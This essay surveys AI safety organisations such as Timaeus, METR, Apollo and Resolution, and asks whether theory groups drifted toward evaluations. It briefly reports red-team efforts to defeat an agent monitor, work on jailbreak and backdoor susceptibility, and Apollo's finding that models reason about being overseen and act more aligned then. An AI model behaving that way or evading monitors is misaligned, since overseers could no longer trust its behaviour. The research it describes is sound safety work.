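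The pace of this research is more encouraging than its results so far. Researchers scaled susceptibilities from a 3-million-parameter transformer to a model 3,000 times as large in about 17 months. It took just over three years to get from the first practical estimator, in August 2023, to a trial of an alignment method. Timaeus started very small, so a larger group with AI assistance might go faster.

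But Timaeus, like Simplex, could build on existing mathematics. Groups that still have to invent their basic concepts, such as agent foundations researchers, can't expect to work as fast without a lot of help from AI.

Patterning's deadline is tight but not impossible to meet. If a company had begun to adopt it in September 2026, johnswentworth's 18 months for engineering and deployment would have ended in March 2028. That leaves about 15 months to spare on Irving's three-year timeline, which runs to the middle of 2029, and about three months on a two-year timeline. Within that margin, researchers would have to fix or replace the sampler, reach models many times larger, show that the method beats simpler ones, and persuade a company to use it. No theory group has yet shown how long that persuasion takes.

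## Have theory-first groups moved toward evaluations and products?

Evaluations (evals) are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and companies, governments and donors have funded them. A theory group that wants AI companies to use its results has a reason to offer evaluations, since companies already want their newest models tested. If theorists had switched to evaluations, that would count against the case for theory on short timelines, because the people who made that case would have stopped acting on it.

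A theory-first group would count as moving toward evaluations or products if it took up evaluations, tools for monitoring or auditing AI, contracts to test models, or software for sale. Experiments that test a theory don't count, since theory-first groups have always run them. A group has drifted if it began mainly with theory and now puts most of its effort into evaluations or products without having planned to. On the public record, none of the five groups founded since 2023 has drifted. Apollo Research, formerly a nonprofit and now a company, changed much more than any of them, but it didn't begin with theory.

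### Timaeus planned evaluations from the start

When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it already expected to create "understanding-based evals". It hoped that researchers who could detect and understand transitions in a model's training could build tests that stop dangerous abilities and values from developing.

Evan Hubinger advised Timaeus and helped lead its first grant. The same year, he gave money to Apollo Research, and in a comment on its *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, he wrote that he was especially excited about combining evaluations for deception with interpretability.

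Timaeus put off evaluations until it had checked its theory and made its methods work on larger models. In its review of 2024, it then announced memorisation and compression projects with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Only the memorisation project is an evaluation in the usual sense. Timaeus also proposed ways to predict how easily someone could trick a model into ignoring its rules, retrain it to do harm, or plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

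The same review also contained plenty of theory. Timaeus wanted exact mathematical results for several simple classes of learning machine. In the most ambitious case, it expected to read the structure of a model's computation, such as its loops and error correction, directly from the geometry of the loss. Since then it has published mostly on interpretability and alignment methods such as patterning. The memorisation test has not appeared in public, and there is no sign that Timaeus ever sold software.

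It also grew enough to add applied projects without dropping existing work. Its first budget was $145,000, of which $142,000 came from a grant through Manifund. By early 2025 it had doubled to eight people, was about to expand to as many as 12, and had around $2.5 million for the year.

Four of the seven people who founded Resolution in June 2026 came from Timaeus. By early August the new organisation had merged with Timaeus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Timaeus had never left theory, so the merger was not a return to it. Timaeus had followed its original plan slowly, and the planned evaluations were still unfinished.

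### ARC's evaluators left, and ARC stayed with theory

ARC built an evaluations team, ARC Evals, alongside its theorists. METR's *Updates* records the team's September 2023 announcement that it would separate from ARC. That December, the team became its own nonprofit under the name METR.

When METR split from ARC, it took the evaluations work with it, and ARC kept its theory programme. In June 2026, Resolution's founders mentioned ARC as one of the theory groups that were expanding. METR tests models before release, reviews the risk reports that AI companies write, and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. In one such project, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

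METR also shows that an evaluations group doesn't have to become a business. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. Donations fund its work, although METR acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It still depends on those companies to some extent, since it could do much less without the access.

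### Apollo became a company, as it had planned

Apollo Research (2023) introduced itself that May as an evaluations organisation. Its agenda was half interpretability and half behavioural tests, both aimed at catching AI that only appears to be aligned. It wanted to become an outside auditor of the big companies' models. When it asked for money on Manifund a few months later, it called its agenda "heavily empirical and conceptually straightforward", which is nearly the opposite of theory-first.

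According to the same funding request, Apollo planned within a year to become a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. It would consider private investors if evaluations looked profitable and donations fell short. Marcus Abramovitch, who also helped fund Timaeus, told Apollo he would prefer a nonprofit to a company that sold auditing.

Apollo Research made the change over about two and a half years. Its *18-month update* (2024) reports that by December 2024 it was earning money from contracts with governments and AI companies. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, had raised money from investors, and was setting up a product team separate from its researchers. The product, Watcher, monitors coding agents. One part blocks dangerous actions as they happen, and another lets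 engineers review past failures.

To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth board seats for independent directors, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Independent directors hold one of three seats now and would hold two of six later, so they could argue against a decision but couldn't block it alone in a simple majority vote.

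Interpretability research was the closest Apollo Research came to foundational work. In late 2024 its team was developing a way to split a network's parameters into the simplest set of subnetworks that explains what the network does, but had tried it only on toy models. Apollo thought most interpretability research followed the AI companies' choices too closely. It wanted to become the independent organisation that would improve and attack the field's methods, and was looking for a large funder for this.

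That ambition seems to have lapsed. Apollo's updates of January and May 2026 do not mention an interpretability team. In November, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* listed staff in science, monitoring and product, governance, operations, and infrastructure and security. Some interpretability research may continue in one of those areas. If it has stopped, the timing is equally consistent with the company giving it up for products, the team leaving, or the method producing disappointing results.

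In the same year that Apollo Research began selling software, its other research moved toward predicting how future models will behave, an aim that theorists would recognise. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts evaluations second, behind what it calls the "Science of Scheming". The researchers want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. They write that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Resolution's founders have much the same complaint about evidence from current models. Apollo's approach is still empirical and includes measuring whether misalignment gets worse as developers train models on longer tasks.

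### Simplex and Dovetail did not move

When Simplex sought funding in 2024, it planned to build benchmarks for testing safety methods rather than AI models. It works with artificial processes whose correct belief states it can calculate, so it can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds those states in a network trained on the processes' output. The funding was to pay two scientists and two engineers to do research for a year. Nothing public suggests that Simplex has since sold tools or tested models for companies. Resolution's founders listed it, along with ARC, among the theory groups that were growing.

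Judging by its public work, Dovetail has not moved either, and its plans still concern definitions and theorems. Orthogonal may no longer be active, but there is no sign that it moved into evaluations first. MIRI left technical research for policy and public communication rather than evaluations.

Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind turned more clearly toward near-term results when it gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. But the team had always done experiments, so the change is evidence of impatience with one ambitious kind of research, not of theorists abandoning theory.

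### Why do groups take on near-term work?

Money is the most obvious explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, nearly 11 times what Timaeus received through Manifund four months later. Apollo's team was larger, but by much less than a factor of 11. However, Open Philanthropy named interpretability as one of Apollo's main subjects, so the grant was not only for evaluations. A later grant of $2,178,700, recorded in *Apollo Research — General Support*, also covered interpretability and governance.

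Even with this support, Apollo was short of secure funding. At the end of 2024 it had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for long-term commitments of at least a million dollars a year. It said that fundraising had taken its leaders away from research and management. These pressures gave it good reason to sell something. When it became a company, it also argued that it could not meet the growing demand for its work as a nonprofit.

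The larger sums that came later don't fit the idea that funders pay only for near-term results:

| When | Recipient | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Apollo | $1.5 million | Evaluations and interpretability |
| October 2023 | Timaeus | $0.14 million | Singular learning theory |
| For 2025 | Timaeus | About $2.5 million | Singular learning theory, with some applied projects |
| February to August 2026 | METR | About $71 million | Evaluations |
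| July 2026 | Resolution | $108 million to $160 million | Theory, and experiments based on it |

These amounts are not strictly comparable. Some are single grants, METR's figure adds up commitments from several donors, and Resolution receives the top of its range only if it meets certain conditions. Funding helps explain why Apollo built a product, but it explains much less about the theorists' choices. Timaeus's budget, for example, grew 17-fold while most of its work remained foundational.

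Governments do find evaluations easier to use than theory. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes how AISI's work changes with the kind of risk. AI companies already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so AISI can try to break those safeguards. When it began to study AI control, no company had defences, so its researchers had to simulate both the defences and the attacks. Alignment is subtler still, and a theorist who studies superintelligence has no existing system for a government to test.

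Another reason is credibility, which Timaeus gave as one of its three motives for near-term work. In 2023, Hubinger worried that Apollo was too small to get access to the best models, but by the end of 2024 Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Groups may need an ally as well as good results to get attention, since Irving told Reed that foreign governments paid more attention to findings from METR and Apollo when AISI presented them alongside its own.

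Timaeus may have gained even more from its link with AISI. Resolution's founders say working together was one of the main reasons they joined forces. If the two applied projects were an important part of that experience, they did more for theory by helping to create a large theory organisation than through any of their published results. But the founders don't say how much those projects mattered, and the two teams had other interests in common.

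Timaeus's remaining motives were scientific. It wanted to validate its techniques on real systems and to learn from today's models how to approach future ones. Validation is a good reason to study real models, since the fault in Timaeus's sampler came to light on one with a billion parameters. But finding that fault required an experiment, not a customer, so the need to test a theory gives theorists no reason to sign contracts or sell software.

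Short timelines might also push people into near-term work, and Apollo is the best evidence for this. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a plan for timelines of two or three years that put monitoring ahead of fundamental work. A year later, Apollo announced that it was building monitoring tools. But its commercial plans went back to 2023, so shorter timelines may have influenced its choice of product more than its decision to sell one.

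The idea that short timelines alone drove theorists into evaluations doesn't fit Timaeus's leaders. They were more explicit about short timelines in 2026 than when they started, and they responded by founding Resolution, a larger theory organisation. If the idea were right, Resolution should be the least theoretical of the five groups.

### What applied work gives to theory, and what it takes

Evaluators can give theorists facts to explain. Apollo has found that models sometimes reason at length about whether someone is overseeing them, and that they appear more aligned when they do. It found this behavior in the ordinary training of frontier models, without trying to produce it. Apollo says such examples make it far easier to study how models learn to game oversight than it was a year earlier. A learning theorist could now try to predict when in training the behavior will appear and check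 the prediction against real cases.

Products can help in the same way. Apollo's researchers build monitors, its product team supplies them to customers, and the failures customers run into go back to the researchers. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay from someone at Apollo, mentions another company, Goodfire, that is building advanced interpretability tools, so a business can also study the internals of neural networks. It is harder to say whether a business can afford research that has no customer for five years.

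However, a theory group can benefit from evaluations without running them, because METR and Apollo publish much of what they find. Running evaluations in-house makes sense mainly when the group's theory leads to a new kind of test, as Timaeus hoped to do with its understanding-based evaluations.

The main loss to theory research is staff time, and small groups lose the largest share. If each of Timaeus's two AISI projects had needed two full-time researchers, they would have taken half of its eight staff, compared with about 7% of an organisation of 60. Deadlines make the problem worse. An evaluator has to report before a company releases its model, but a proof usually has no such deadline, so a researcher responsible for both is likely to postpone the proof.

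Paying customers also influence which questions a group studies. A company that runs coding agents wants to stop them from leaking passwords, and a good monitor can do that without anyone knowing why an agent tried. Apollo says it chooses problems whose solutions it expects to carry over to far more capable AI. Some of the solutions may carry over, but a customer has no reason to prefer them to ones that don't.

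Contracts could also make a group reluctant to criticise the companies that pay it. Clark valued Resolution's independence because it would leave the founders free to raise the alarm about a frontier company. The concern is reasonable, but Apollo's public statements so far don't show this reluctance. In September 2026, after years of paid work for AI companies, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

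### Large sums for theory

By 2026 some of the biggest sums in AI safety were going to theory. Resolution received its grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had helped Apollo start up three years earlier. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

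Resolution has $108 million in guaranteed funding. Another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Neither published condition requires an evaluation, a product or a result that a company can use soon. Part of the $108 million is for small grants to other alignment researchers and to shared services that the field relies on. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the equity that AI companies offer.

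Resolution's base grant may not last as long as it seems. With 60 staff costing $500,000 each per year, including computing (figures chosen only for illustration), the grant would last 3.6 years. If heavy use of AI doubled the cost per person, it would last 1.8 years, and Resolution would have to find new donors before Irving's three-year timeline ran out.

Theorists can also apply to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up to fund alignment research around the world. The institute says the fund is worth over £27 million, while Resolution's founders, some of whom helped run it, put it at £30 million. Most grants are for up to £1 million, several times Timaeus's first budget. The fund also supports work outside theory, and one of its expert advisers runs Redwood Research, which works on AI control. But two other advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and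 Shafi Goldwasser, praise the project specifically for seeking provable guarantees.

The project weakens the claim that governments and companies will pay only for near-term work. Its backers include agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. It also came from an institute that does a great deal of testing. ARC, a theory group, gave rise to an evaluations organisation, and AISI's alignment team then left a government institute to help start a theory organisation. (Irving's reasons for leaving were partly personal, since his family was moving back to California.)

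RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is another new organisation like Resolution. It is a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields. They want to define safety properties in advance and then design systems that provably have them, as cryptographers do for secure messages. They value testing for finding failures, but argue that it can't show that a whole class of failures is absent.

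### Can Resolution avoid the pull toward urgent work?

Resolution's founders worry that their own organisation could drift too, toward urgent safety work on the systems that come before ASI. They think this work is hard for anyone inside an AI company to resist, and they expect to feel some of the same pressure. They hope to limit it by making a portfolio of different bets part of the culture from the beginning, and by supporting independent groups that work on other things.

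Resolution calls its structure federated because the research directors largely run their own areas. It aims to keep the focus and strong opinions of a small team inside an organisation of 40 to 80 people. This structure should help a director who believes in a slow project continue with it even if another team turns to something more pressing.

But directors do not control the whole budget. When Resolution advertised in August for a chief operating officer, the job included working with Irving on how to divide money among the research bets, building closer partnerships with frontier companies, and raising about ten times as much again. Each of these could favour near-term work. Resolution plans to raise the larger sum after it has shown success with partly automated research, and results that work on a current model are the easiest to show donors. Closer partners at the AI companies will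 also have urgent problems of their own to suggest.

So far Resolution has moved toward theory rather than evaluations. It was approaching 30 staff in early August, and by early September it had added the agent foundations team, whose other members are Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are studying how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and whether game theory needs better foundations. Gillen says they expect this research to be of little use if ASI comes soon, so an organisation moving toward evaluations would be unlikely to hire them.

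The team's plans also suggest that the directors have real autonomy. Resolution did not intend at launch to recruit people who still needed a lot of mentoring, but Gillen's team expects to take on interns and junior researchers later. The team was also open about its reservations when it joined. Gillen had worried that a focus on automation might lead Resolution to improve AI capabilities, and the team does not want to appear to endorse everything else Resolution does. It expects to disagree at times with other teams about what to work on. Resolution plans to publish some of those discussions, which would help outsiders notice if urgent work began to crowd out other work.
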